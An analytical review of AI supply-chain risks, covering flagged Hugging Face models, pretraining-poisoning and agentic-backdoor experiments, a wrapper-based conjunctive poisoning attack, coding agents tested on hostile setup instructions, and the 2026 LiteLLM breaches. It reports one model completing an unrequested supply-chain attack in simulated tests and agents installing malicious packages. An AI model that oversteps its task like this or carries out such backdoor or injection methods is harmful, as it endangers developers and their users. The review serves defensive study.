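A dangerous model on a registry does little harm if nobody uses it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the use of 16,977 flagged models in other people's software. The Adelaide University researchers took their list in January 2026 from a database run by the security company Protect AI, whose scanner Hugging Face uses. The scanner looks for files that could run code when opened, hidden changes to a model's architecture, and unsafe operations while a model is running.

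The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of each model and downloaded every file that contained it. They also checked whether those files' repositories (project folders) published any packages. To find derived models, they used the base-model labels on Hugging Face. Finally, they searched the code of Spaces, small web applications that Hugging Face hosts for its users.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
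|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Packages from those repositories | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Models fine-tuned from flagged ones | 136 | 419 derived models, with 22,963 downloads |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

The search found about 22% of the flagged models in at least one public repository. These models are linked to packages only indirectly, through repositories that mention a flagged model and also publish a package, most often a container image. The package may not contain the model. The scanner had flagged only 43 of the 419 derived models. The rest may be safe or may never have been scanned.

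A flag does not prove that a model is malicious. The flagged model with the most mentions is a tiny one made by Hugging Face itself, which developers use mainly in automated tests. The one with the most fine-tuned descendants, 100 of them, is an image-recognition model that its developer, Ultralytics, published under its own account. Nguyen and colleagues at one point describe the flagged models as "confirmed malicious artifacts", but that is hard to reconcile with these examples, and "vulnerable", the word they use elsewhere, fits better.

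A mention in code doesn't prove that anyone loads the model either. For a rough comparison, Jewitt and colleagues found model names in Python files from 194,674 repositories in their own GitHub search, and confirmed that 167,959 of these (86%) contained code that loads a model. The share could be lower in the Adelaide search, which also covered other kinds of file. Loading code may also be in an abandoned project that nobody runs.

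On the other hand, the search could not cover private repositories or companies' internal model stores, and it would miss a program that assembles a model's name from several pieces. Nguyen and colleagues think their count of 5,040 projects is probably a lower bound. That is reasonable for projects that refer to flagged models, but it doesn't mean that at least 5,040 projects are in danger.

### Four patterns of use

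The Adelaide researchers next examined how programs handle these models. They narrowed the sample to 1,156 Python files in 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same placeholder and turned each program into a graph of how information moves through it. They then used an algorithm to search for the arrangements that recurred most often around the placeholder. After removing overlaps, they sorted the remaining 195 arrangements into four patterns.

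The two most widespread patterns were direct usage and local propagation. In direct usage, the developer writes the model's name in the call to the function that downloads or loads it. In local propagation, the program first stores the name in a variable, or downloads the file and passes its location to a loading function. The most frequent form of direct usage occurred 121 times in code for Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, and the most frequent form of local propagation occurred 115 times.

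In method propagation, which is rarer, the model's name passes through a function that the developer wrote, so somebody reading the final loading command may not see which model it loads. In condition-guarded propagation, the program loads the model only in certain circumstances, for instance when there is no saved copy. The conditions that the researchers saw determined whether to load a model or which one to load, and none checked whether the file was genuine.

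Across all four patterns, Nguyen and colleagues found no code that verified a model's hash or its provenance. This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but it doesn't show that nobody makes them. The algorithm looks for frequent arrangements, so it could miss a check that only a few developers use. Before searching, the researchers also discarded most text values other than the model's name, so a developer who had used an identifier to tie the program to one exact version of a model might look the same as one who had not. Some companies may also scan models before developers can download them, which would leave no trace in the program.

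The researchers then checked whether the programs loaded flagged models in a way that could trigger the reported problem. They identified 554 loading paths and judged 553 of them vulnerable. Of these, 533 involved files that could run code when opened. In 272 of those cases, according to the researchers, the loading function had no safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer had switched off a safeguard or not mentioned it. Separately, 48 paths explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run.

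The figure of 553 probably overstates the danger for people with up-to-date software, because leaving out a safety setting can be harmless. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default restricted what a checkpoint can run. Keras also has its safe mode on by default. A developer who leaves out the setting is relying on the default in the installed version, which may be old.

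Programs written for different AI libraries often fetched their models through the same few Hugging Face download functions. The researchers suggest adding warnings to these functions, so that developers who request a flagged model see the warning before the download starts.

### A popular sentiment model

Nguyen and colleagues follow one model through all four kinds of reuse. The model classifies text in several languages as positive or negative, and users have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. Protect AI flagged it because opening its pickle file could run code. The researchers found 594 mentions of it in 449 repositories, 82 Spaces that use it and 24 models fine-tuned from it. Five repositories publish container images that the researchers say include the model.

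One of the projects, the office automation tool Activepieces, names the model in its Hugging Face plug-in and publishes container images. The researchers treat this as a sign that the model has reached production software. However, the plug-in is written in TypeScript, which doesn't normally open Python pickles, so it more likely sends text to a service that runs the model elsewhere. In that case, a malicious file would threaten the service's computers rather than those of Activepieces users, although users would still depend on the model's answers.

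Some Spaces load the model directly, so its file could run code on Hugging Face's servers. The researchers call this a plausible attack route but do not report any use of it.

### How common pickle still is

The usual replacement for pickle is safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers without any instructions to run. Converting a model to safetensors doesn't convert the models derived from it. Only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from the sentiment model use safetensors. The other 20 still use pickle, and several of them triggered warnings about what their files import.

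The Adelaide researchers started with models that a scanner had flagged, so their figures don't measure how common pickle is overall. Of the 289 flagged models in their analysis of loading code, 237 had problems with code that could run when the model was opened. A high share is expected because the scanner looks for this problem. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Siddiq and others, which found that unsafe formats remain common even though safer ones exist.

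Longpre and colleagues provide an indirect figure for a much larger group. They took model sizes from Hugging Face's safetensors field where it recorded one, which it did for only 23.6% of the 851,000 models in their main sample. The other 76% can't all be pickle files, because developers also use formats such as ONNX and GGUF, and some safetensors files may lack a recorded size. The sample ends in August 2025 and counts a model with 200 downloads the same as one with millions.

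## Experiments with poisoned data, altered models and coding agents

To learn what a corrupted component would do inside a system, researchers attack systems they have set up themselves. Counting the programs that load flagged models doesn't reveal this. Each experiment assumes the attacker has some access, such as the ability to add documents to the training data or edit a project's setup instructions. A 90% success rate means little if no outsider could get that access.

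### Tampering with the web

Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that outsiders could cheaply tamper with the data used to train large models. Some image datasets, such as LAION-400M, are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some website owners have let their domain names lapse, and anyone who buys those names can serve different pictures to developers who download the dataset later. About $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M (roughly 40,000 images), according to a summary in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

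The researchers' other attack targeted Wikipedia, which publishes copies of itself on a schedule. If an attacker edits an article just before the copying starts, the copy keeps the edit even if volunteers remove it from the site minutes later.

Both routes look narrower now, at least for language models. A dataset's publisher can defeat the picture swap by recording a hash of each picture. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of training text. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the public web. Graf and colleagues also note that the 2023 work did not test whether the poison would survive the cleaning that developers do before training.

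### 250 documents

Earlier experiments usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead tested an attacker who can add a fixed number of documents, with any content, to the training data but can't change anything else. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

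The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (chunks of text a few letters long, not the access tokens that attackers steal). The poisoned data was meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write nonsense after the trigger.

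The team measured nonsense using perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the score by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised the score by more than 200 in models of every size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The main runs used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. The poisoned share was therefore:

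600 million parameters: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

13 billion parameters: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a model of any size, the attacker's work stays the same as developers collect more web pages, any of which could be poisoned. If the attacker instead needed a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models would be much harder to poison. At 0.1%, the smallest model would take about 7,000 documents of this length, the largest about 155,000, and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens about six million. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for 10 trillion tokens, though, and the largest model tested, at 13 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

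Twenty times as much clean text didn't weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The attacker probably also benefits because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the clean documents don't teach the model any other response to it.

The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This experiment is closer to the retailer's situation, because a dishonest worker at its labelling firm could add poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that researchers know less about how practical this kind of access is.

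The experiment leaves out most of what would happen to a poisoned document in a real company. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so no filter could remove them. They also did not test whether a backdoor from this first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Writing nonsense is a fairly simple behaviour to teach and would be of limited use to most attackers.

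### Would the documents reach the training data?

Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI examined one way in: comments on other people's web pages. Their attacker has no special access, only software that posts comments automatically. The team took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced some of those comments with poisoned ones in their saved copies and ran the pages through the tools used to prepare Dolma 3. About 72% of the poisoned comments survived the step that extracts text from a page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a randomly chosen page would carry poison into the training data:

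0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 documents through would take about 190,000 pages. But an attacker would use only pages with comments, where the chance is about 4%, so the number falls to roughly 6,300. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers didn't post on live websites, where moderators and spam filters would remove some comments.

It's also doubtful that 250 comments would have the same effect as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, because the comments averaged fewer than 40 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed nonsense like that used in the 250-document study, but about two thirds of the false claims they tested survived.

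False claims in training data had a modest effect on finished models. The researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean examples of helpful answers, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. About 40% of the original effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the largest.

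### From nonsense to commands

A backdoor that runs code would be far more useful to an attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant one that survives the whole process of building an agent, a model that can act on a computer as well as write text. Carlini and Rando worked on both this study and the 250-document study, so this one wasn't an independent check on the other.

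The attacker in this experiment can add documents that make up at most 0.1% of the training text and knows nothing about the later training. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to teach them to carry out requests by typing commands. The backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker controls the script, so they can change what the backdoor does long after the developer has finished training.

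The team compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an agent responds to the trigger with the command, and others were ordinary technical notes that stated the connection between the two as fact. The notes worked much better, so a filter that removes fake conversations would miss the more effective poison. The researchers think that clean conversations in later training overwrite a response learned by imitation but don't correct a false claim the model has learned.

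They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear naturally in a request from someone at that company. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model after all its training, using the technical notes:

| Poisoned documents | Trigger | Requests with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
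|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| About 500,000 | Punctuation | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 50,000 (one run) | Punctuation | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 (one run) | Punctuation | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 250 (one run) | File path | 0% | 0% |

The abstract reports an attack success rate of roughly 92%, counting a request as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is fair for a popular agent, but the last column is a better guide to what happens on a single occasion.

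The 92.7% result used about half a million poisoned documents. The researchers also tried 250 documents in five runs, across all three model sizes, and the attack never worked. These documents were about 200 tokens each, much shorter than those used by Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much poisoned text. Even 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more poisoned text than the earlier study used, produced the command in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. So 250 documents may be enough to make a base model produce nonsense, but this experiment gives no evidence that they are enough to make a finished agent produce a working command.

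The right number of poisoned documents would be hard to work out from these results because they vary so much. With the punctuation trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents produced the command at least once for 20.8% of requests. Three models of the same size, trained on ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger body of text, did so for between 0.3% and 9.4% of requests.

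The file path may be a weaker trigger than it appears. The requests containing it asked the agent to set something up, and one published example mentions a remote setup script, so downloading something was a natural response. For the punctuation trigger, the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The reported controls don't include setup requests with other file paths, so it isn't clear how much of the effect depended on the company's name. The poison was clearly responsible for the specific command, since models trained without the poison never produced it.

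Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked better in larger models, and they expect very large ones to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after clean training. It's hard to tell why the results disagree, because one experiment planted a fixed command and the other a preference, and they measured success differently. Neither tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters, so I wouldn't put much weight on extending either trend to the models that companies sell.

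Hu and colleagues also poisoned the text after the usual cleaning, so their results don't account for filtering either.

### A genuine model in a hostile wrapper

A poisoned model has altered weights, though the theorems on undetectable backdoors suggest that nobody may be able to spot the change. The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) changes the files around the model and leaves the weights alone. One is the wrapper, the code that turns a user's question into a prompt and formats the model's answer. The other is the metadata, a settings file that the wrapper reads. The attacker repackages a genuine model with altered versions of both and uploads the bundle to a site that developers trust.

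The wrapper contains innocent-looking text that serves as a marker. The settings file contains a digital fingerprint of the marker, which the attacker computes with a secret key, and another of the whole wrapper. When the model has produced its answer, the wrapper calculates both fingerprints again. It alters the answer if both match and otherwise passes it on unchanged. "Conjunctive" refers to this requirement that both match. Someone who inspects only the settings file will see two meaningless strings, and someone who inspects only the wrapper won't find a readable trigger.

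Suppose the retailer downloads such a bundle and checks the weights against the hash that the laboratory published. The hashes match because the weights are the laboratory's. Testing the model by itself wouldn't reveal the change either, since the wrapper alters the answer only after the model has finished, and the altered answer might then reach a customer.

Arif and colleagues tested this on fifteen models, and the two-part check worked as designed every time. In the five models they examined most closely, the altered output was visible in 91–100% of cases. They used only harmless alterations, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer. Reordering the sources in an answer worked 0.5% of the time, mainly because few answers listed any sources.

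Testing fifteen models adds less than it might seem to, as Arif and colleagues acknowledge, because the hostile code runs after the model and would work with almost any of them. A bigger problem for the attacker is that the secret key isn't in the bundle and must be supplied on the machine where the wrapper runs. The researchers say only that it arrives through outside configuration, such as a local setting. An attacker who can change settings on the retailer's machines already has access to them and may have easier ways to do damage.

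They also tried simpler versions that put the whole trigger in the wrapper or the settings file. These worked too but were easier to detect. I think a simple version is the more likely threat, since few people read a wrapper before using it.

According to the researchers, a signature that covers the whole bundle blocks the attack. This works if the retailer requires the laboratory's signature, because the altered files will then fail the check. But if the retailer accepts a signature from whoever uploaded the bundle, the attacker can sign it, much as someone with the right to publish XZ Utils released the corrupted versions.

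### Coding agents and hostile instructions

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files and run commands on a developer's computer. Developers often use one to set up a newly downloaded project by reading its instructions and installing the packages they list. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested what happens when those instructions are malicious. They assumed an attacker who could edit the project's documentation and settings, register packages under misleading names and run a package server, but had no access to the developer's machine.

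The researchers tested nine combinations of four coding agents (Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor) and seven models. Bagmar gives a Microsoft email address, and Microsoft owns GitHub, so he has an interest in the results. The researchers gave each agent an ordinary request to set up the project, without mentioning security. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided it or warned about it before installing anything, because installation can run the attacker's code.

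The table adds up the results for the nine combinations and gives the worst and best among them.

| Hostile instruction | Caught in total | Worst and best combination |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 | 29 and 30 of 30 |
| A plausible variant of a name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 | 2 and 30 of 30 |
| A private package server that also offers a fake copy of a public package | 55 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
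| An untrusted package server on the developer's own machine | 17 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| An untrusted package server at a public web address | 30 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| A server address hidden in the list of packages | 25 of 90 | 0 and 10 of 10 |
| An old version of a package with a known flaw | 0 of 270 | 0 and 0 of 30 |
| An error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 | 10 and 10 of 10 |

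The agents were much better at noticing a wrong name than a wrong source. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that models have read many security warnings about misspelled packages, whereas many companies have a legitimate reason to use an extra package server. The attack that uses a fake copy of a public package exploits this. The project needs something from the private server, but that server also offers a fake version of a popular testing tool with a very high version number. The installer compares the fake with the real copy and picks the one with the higher number.

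Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught everything in the table except the old versions. Before refusing to use the server on the developer's machine, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected passwords and keys. In Copilot CLI, the same model caught this attack in only 9 of 30 runs. But when the server was at a public address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the attack in all ten runs in Copilot CLI and none of ten in Claude Code.

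Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first difference to Claude Code's pause before running a command, and the second to security advice in Copilot CLI's built-in instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't confirm either because it changes the whole program around the model. It does show that a company can't judge an agent only by which model it uses.

The models could often recognise an attack they had initially missed. In a separate test, Sonnet installed the malicious package from the untrusted server in all ten runs. When the user then casually asked for a security review, Sonnet identified the problem every time, but the malicious code had already run.

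Some of the failures are less serious than they look in the table. Developers often run a package server on their own machine for good reasons, and Bagmar and Saraf left that scenario out of a later test because an agent could reasonably trust such a server. Installing an old version with a known flaw is careless, but it doesn't immediately run an attacker's code, and the project had asked for that version. Most of the other attacks were tested with a single example, repeated ten times, so a different package or web address might give different results. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether a hurried developer would do better.

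### Packages that don't exist

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that models often invent, and so may not have to edit any instructions. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., first released in 2024) found that, on average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models tested are now old, and they couldn't look anything up or try an installation while writing code.

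There is much less evidence about current agents. Bagmar and Saraf gave their seven models a project that used the package Celery but didn't list it in the documentation. Every model worked out the correct name in every run. That is mildly reassuring, but the test was easy because Celery is popular and has the same name in the code as in the registry. A model could more easily guess the name of an obscure package wrong.

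Another of their tests shows what can happen when an agent does request a missing package. The instructions for a project written in Rust misspelled a package name, and nobody had registered the misspelling. All three models ended up with the correct package, but only Opus 4.8 recognised the name as a possible attack. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 corrected the spelling because the build failed. If an attacker had registered the misspelled name, there might have been no build failure to alert them.

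### From success rates to frequency

Experiments can show that an attack works and what it costs, given the access the researchers assumed, but not how often anyone carries it out. Suppose the retailer's engineers use agents to set up 200 projects a year, and the agents follow 70% of hostile instructions. If one project in a thousand is hostile, the retailer can expect a compromise about every seven years. If one in a million is hostile, it can expect one about every 7,000 years. Bagmar and Saraf measured a rate of roughly 70% for hidden server addresses, but none of the experiments measures the share of projects that are hostile.

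The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's models in simulation with cyber safeguards switched off. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates don't show how often either model would do this in normal use.

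Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Singla and colleagues of 117,062 dependency changes in real projects. Coding agents chose versions with known flaws in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for humans. This suggests that agents are somewhat more careless than people, but the study did not measure how often these choices led to attacks.

Bagmar and Saraf also searched GitHub for projects that direct the installer to an extra package server. Excluding projects that use well-known legitimate servers, they estimated that there were between one thousand and a few thousand for each of the three packaging systems they examined. They call the remaining servers untrusted but don't report whether any of them distributed malicious packages, and many could be ordinary company servers.

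## Two compromises of the LiteLLM gateway in 2026

Attackers put malware into official releases of LiteLLM in March and October 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway of the kind the furniture retailer uses, and a company of the same name maintains it. Investigators have reconstructed both attacks in detail, though much of the record comes from the company itself.

### What a gateway holds

An application sends its request to LiteLLM in OpenAI's format. LiteLLM translates the request for the model the customer has chosen from more than 100, attaches the customer's key for that model's provider, and returns every answer in the same format. According to its documentation, it can also retry a failed request or send it to another provider. The retailer's engineers can therefore write their code once and change models later.

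NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that an attacker who breaks into a gateway gets access to every provider behind it. A specialist quoted in SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* argued that companies should assess a gateway like a secrets manager (a program that guards passwords and keys) rather than like an ordinary open-source package. Keys can also leak without an attack. LiteLLM reported a bug, dated six days before the March attack, that could copy customers' keys into the gateway's logs in plain text.

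Some people install the LiteLLM Python package as a library in their own program, often without knowing it, because an agent framework they chose depends on it. Others run the full gateway server, called the LiteLLM proxy, often from a ready-made container image.

### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack began at another company, Aqua Security, which makes a free tool called Trivy that scans software for known flaws. Aqua had replaced a credential but had not fully revoked the old one. SOCRadar, a security company, traces the whole chain of attacks to that mistake.

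On 19 March a group calling itself TeamPCP used Aqua's automated account to publish a corrupted version of Trivy, according to Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough access can move it. A pipeline that specified an older version by its tag could therefore receive the attackers' code instead.

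LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline to check its software for flaws. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) blames three features of that pipeline: it fetched Trivy without fixing a version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries. The corrupted scanner could read those credentials, although it did not need them to scan. Dholakia and Jaff are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, so this is the company's account of its own failings.

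At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, five days after the attack on Trivy, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. PyPI stopped new installations by quarantining both versions about 40 minutes after the first appeared, and had deleted them by 16:00. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) still warned that anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 might be affected.

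The two versions carried similar malware but started it differently. In 1.82.7, the attackers hid it in the proxy code, so it ran only when a program loaded that part of LiteLLM. Someone who used LiteLLM purely as a library might never have triggered it. Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth startup file (HiddenLayer, *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, 2026), so the malware ran whenever anyone started Python in an environment where that version was installed, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM.

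This more aggressive method helped expose the attack. The .pth file launched the malware in a new Python process, which read the same .pth file as it started and launched another, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. A developer, McMahon, found his machine frozen, traced the problem to the newly installed package, and published his findings, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Snyk considers the runaway copying a mistake by the attackers. Without it, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

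The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys that developers use to log in to remote machines, and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted this data and sent it to the attackers. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* identifies two destinations, one for each version, with addresses that imitated LiteLLM and the security company Checkmarx. Trend Micro also found a component that let the attackers run more code later, and tools for spreading through a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers together).

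### The rest of the TeamPCP campaign

TeamPCP publicly claimed responsibility for the attack. Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, said the servers and methods also matched the group's earlier work. By his count, its month-long campaign had reached five distribution systems: GitHub's pipeline add-ons, Docker Hub for container images, npm, PyPI, and OpenVSX, a registry of extensions for code editors. The group had also put malware in KICS, a scanner from Checkmarx, and Wiz found that the malware in LiteLLM collected the same kinds of data.

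Most of those targets had nothing to do with AI. Endor Labs thinks TeamPCP chose tools that tend to run where valuable credentials are stored, as both gateways and security scanners do. Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig told SC Media that the March attack was opportunistic. Published descriptions of the malware concern credential theft, and the attackers do not seem to have planned to change what models tell users. This is good evidence that ordinary supply chain attacks can affect AI software, but weak evidence that the attackers were interested in it because it was AI.

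### Did the March release come out of LiteLLM's pipeline?

In the March compromise, malicious code ran inside LiteLLM's pipeline and could read the pipeline's credentials. LiteLLM believes the attackers then bypassed its normal release process and uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. If so, Cesarano and Monperrus are only partly right that the March release came out of a compromised pipeline, because the pipeline was compromised but did not produce the release.

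An advisory on the malicious packages supports this version, attributing the upload to "an API Token exposure from an exploited Trivy dependency", as quoted by longform.social. An attacker with such a token can publish from any computer.

Other reports differ. NetSPI reported that the attackers had taken over a core maintainer's GitHub account and used the pipeline to insert the malware. Boost Security Labs also reports that a researcher pointed to Dholakia's GitHub account as the pivot of the attack. LiteLLM's own report is not entirely consistent, because it mentions unauthorised access to the "publishing pipeline" in one passage but says in another that the attackers bypassed it.

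Endor Labs found that the malicious code was absent from LiteLLM's public source code. This doesn't show whether LiteLLM's pipeline built the malicious release, because the pipeline did build the October release, and the public source for that release was also clean.

Direct upload is still the more likely explanation for March. It fits the theft of a PyPI credential, and LiteLLM reported that its official container images were clean, which it attributes to their pinned dependencies. But the pipeline also held credentials for publishing images, so the attackers may have been able to corrupt the images too.

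### The archive that surfaced in August

In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud division AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) adds that CloudSEK put the number of exposed organisations at nearly 2,500. If the two companies studied the same archive, their similar totals do not independently confirm each other.

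A domain in the archive doesn't prove that anyone broke into the company that owns it. The configuration files of almost any AWS customer contain Amazon addresses, for example. A small supplier's stolen files might include a login for a system at Samsung, which would put Samsung at risk even if it had never installed LiteLLM. How far the total overstates the number of infected companies depends on how Hudson Rock handled such cases.

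SOCRadar reports about 434,000 files from release pipelines, while Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports "hundreds of thousands of CI/CD pipelines". If both figures come from the same archive, the second is probably a misreading, because one pipeline can produce many files. Ofonagoro also states in his headline that the attack exposed credentials, but writes more cautiously in his summary that the releases "may have exposed" them.

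Two victims of the campaign described their own cases in detail. LiteLLM concluded that it had lost its credentials through the corrupted Trivy, and McMahon documented the infection of his machine. A list of 2,488 domains points to many other companies that may have lost credentials, may have replaced them in time, or may not know whether they lost any.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It moved releases to a private repository, replaced the stored PyPI token with trusted publishing, signed its container images, and let only one account, tied to a particular laptop in its office, approve releases (IT-Administrator, *LiteLLM*). The second attacker bypassed all these measures, starting with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally made public.

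Two days after the attack, Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security, and Wang, one of its engineers, set out the company's final account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026). The timeline below follows their account as reproduced in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | Someone at LiteLLM publishes a settings file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon remove the file and mark its keys for revocation, but nobody revokes the master key. |
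| 10 October | The attacker uses the master key to enter the tool and takes a GitHub token that belongs to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. |
| 10 October, 22:11–22:12 | The attacker uses LiteLLM's own pipelines to steal the tokens of two engineers, then deletes the records of those runs. |
| Week of 21 October | LiteLLM temporarily lets any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it can publish fixes more often. |
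| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the protection on the code and points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository. |
| 11:39–11:40 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI. |
| 11:46 | The corrupted container images appear. |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release. |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack. |
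| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package. |
| 14:20 | Docker Hub stops serving the corrupted images. |

The internal tool needed a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. LiteLLM had given it an owner's token without narrowing the permissions, so the attacker could change every repository the company had. A token that only allowed the tool to propose those changes would have been much less useful to the attacker.

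The lookalike repository belonged to an account called "Berri-AI", while the real one belongs to "BerriAI". After the attacker changed the setting, LiteLLM's pipeline fetched code from the wrong account and built, signed and published it as usual. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. The stricter rule on approvals might not have prevented this, because someone with an owner's token may have been able to change that rule too.

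On the day of the attack, LiteLLM initially suspected that the tokens had leaked through the logs of an internal copy of its gateway. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sometimes included a developer's GitHub token in text that the gateway recorded, and LiteLLM thought the attacker had reached those logs through a recently fixed flaw. The company later said parts of its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete and named Jensen and Wang's report as the authoritative version. Articles from the first two days, including those by Help Net Security and IT-Administrator, still give the earlier explanation.

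### What the October malware did

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, a Microsoft report by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), says that the October malware also ran whenever Python started. The attacker again used a .pth file and added a file called sitecustomize.py, which Python also looks for at startup. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* notes that checking for the malware with the standard command for listing installed packages would start it, because that command is itself a Python program.

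This malware targeted AI users more directly. Besides cloud and developer credentials, it looked for the login files of the coding tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also tried to copy the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. Researchers at the security company Socket told Help Net Security that the code shows what the attacker wanted but doesn't prove that the attempt succeeded on any particular gateway. A separate component regularly checked a file on GitHub for the address of more code to download. The file was empty when Socket checked it on 21 October.

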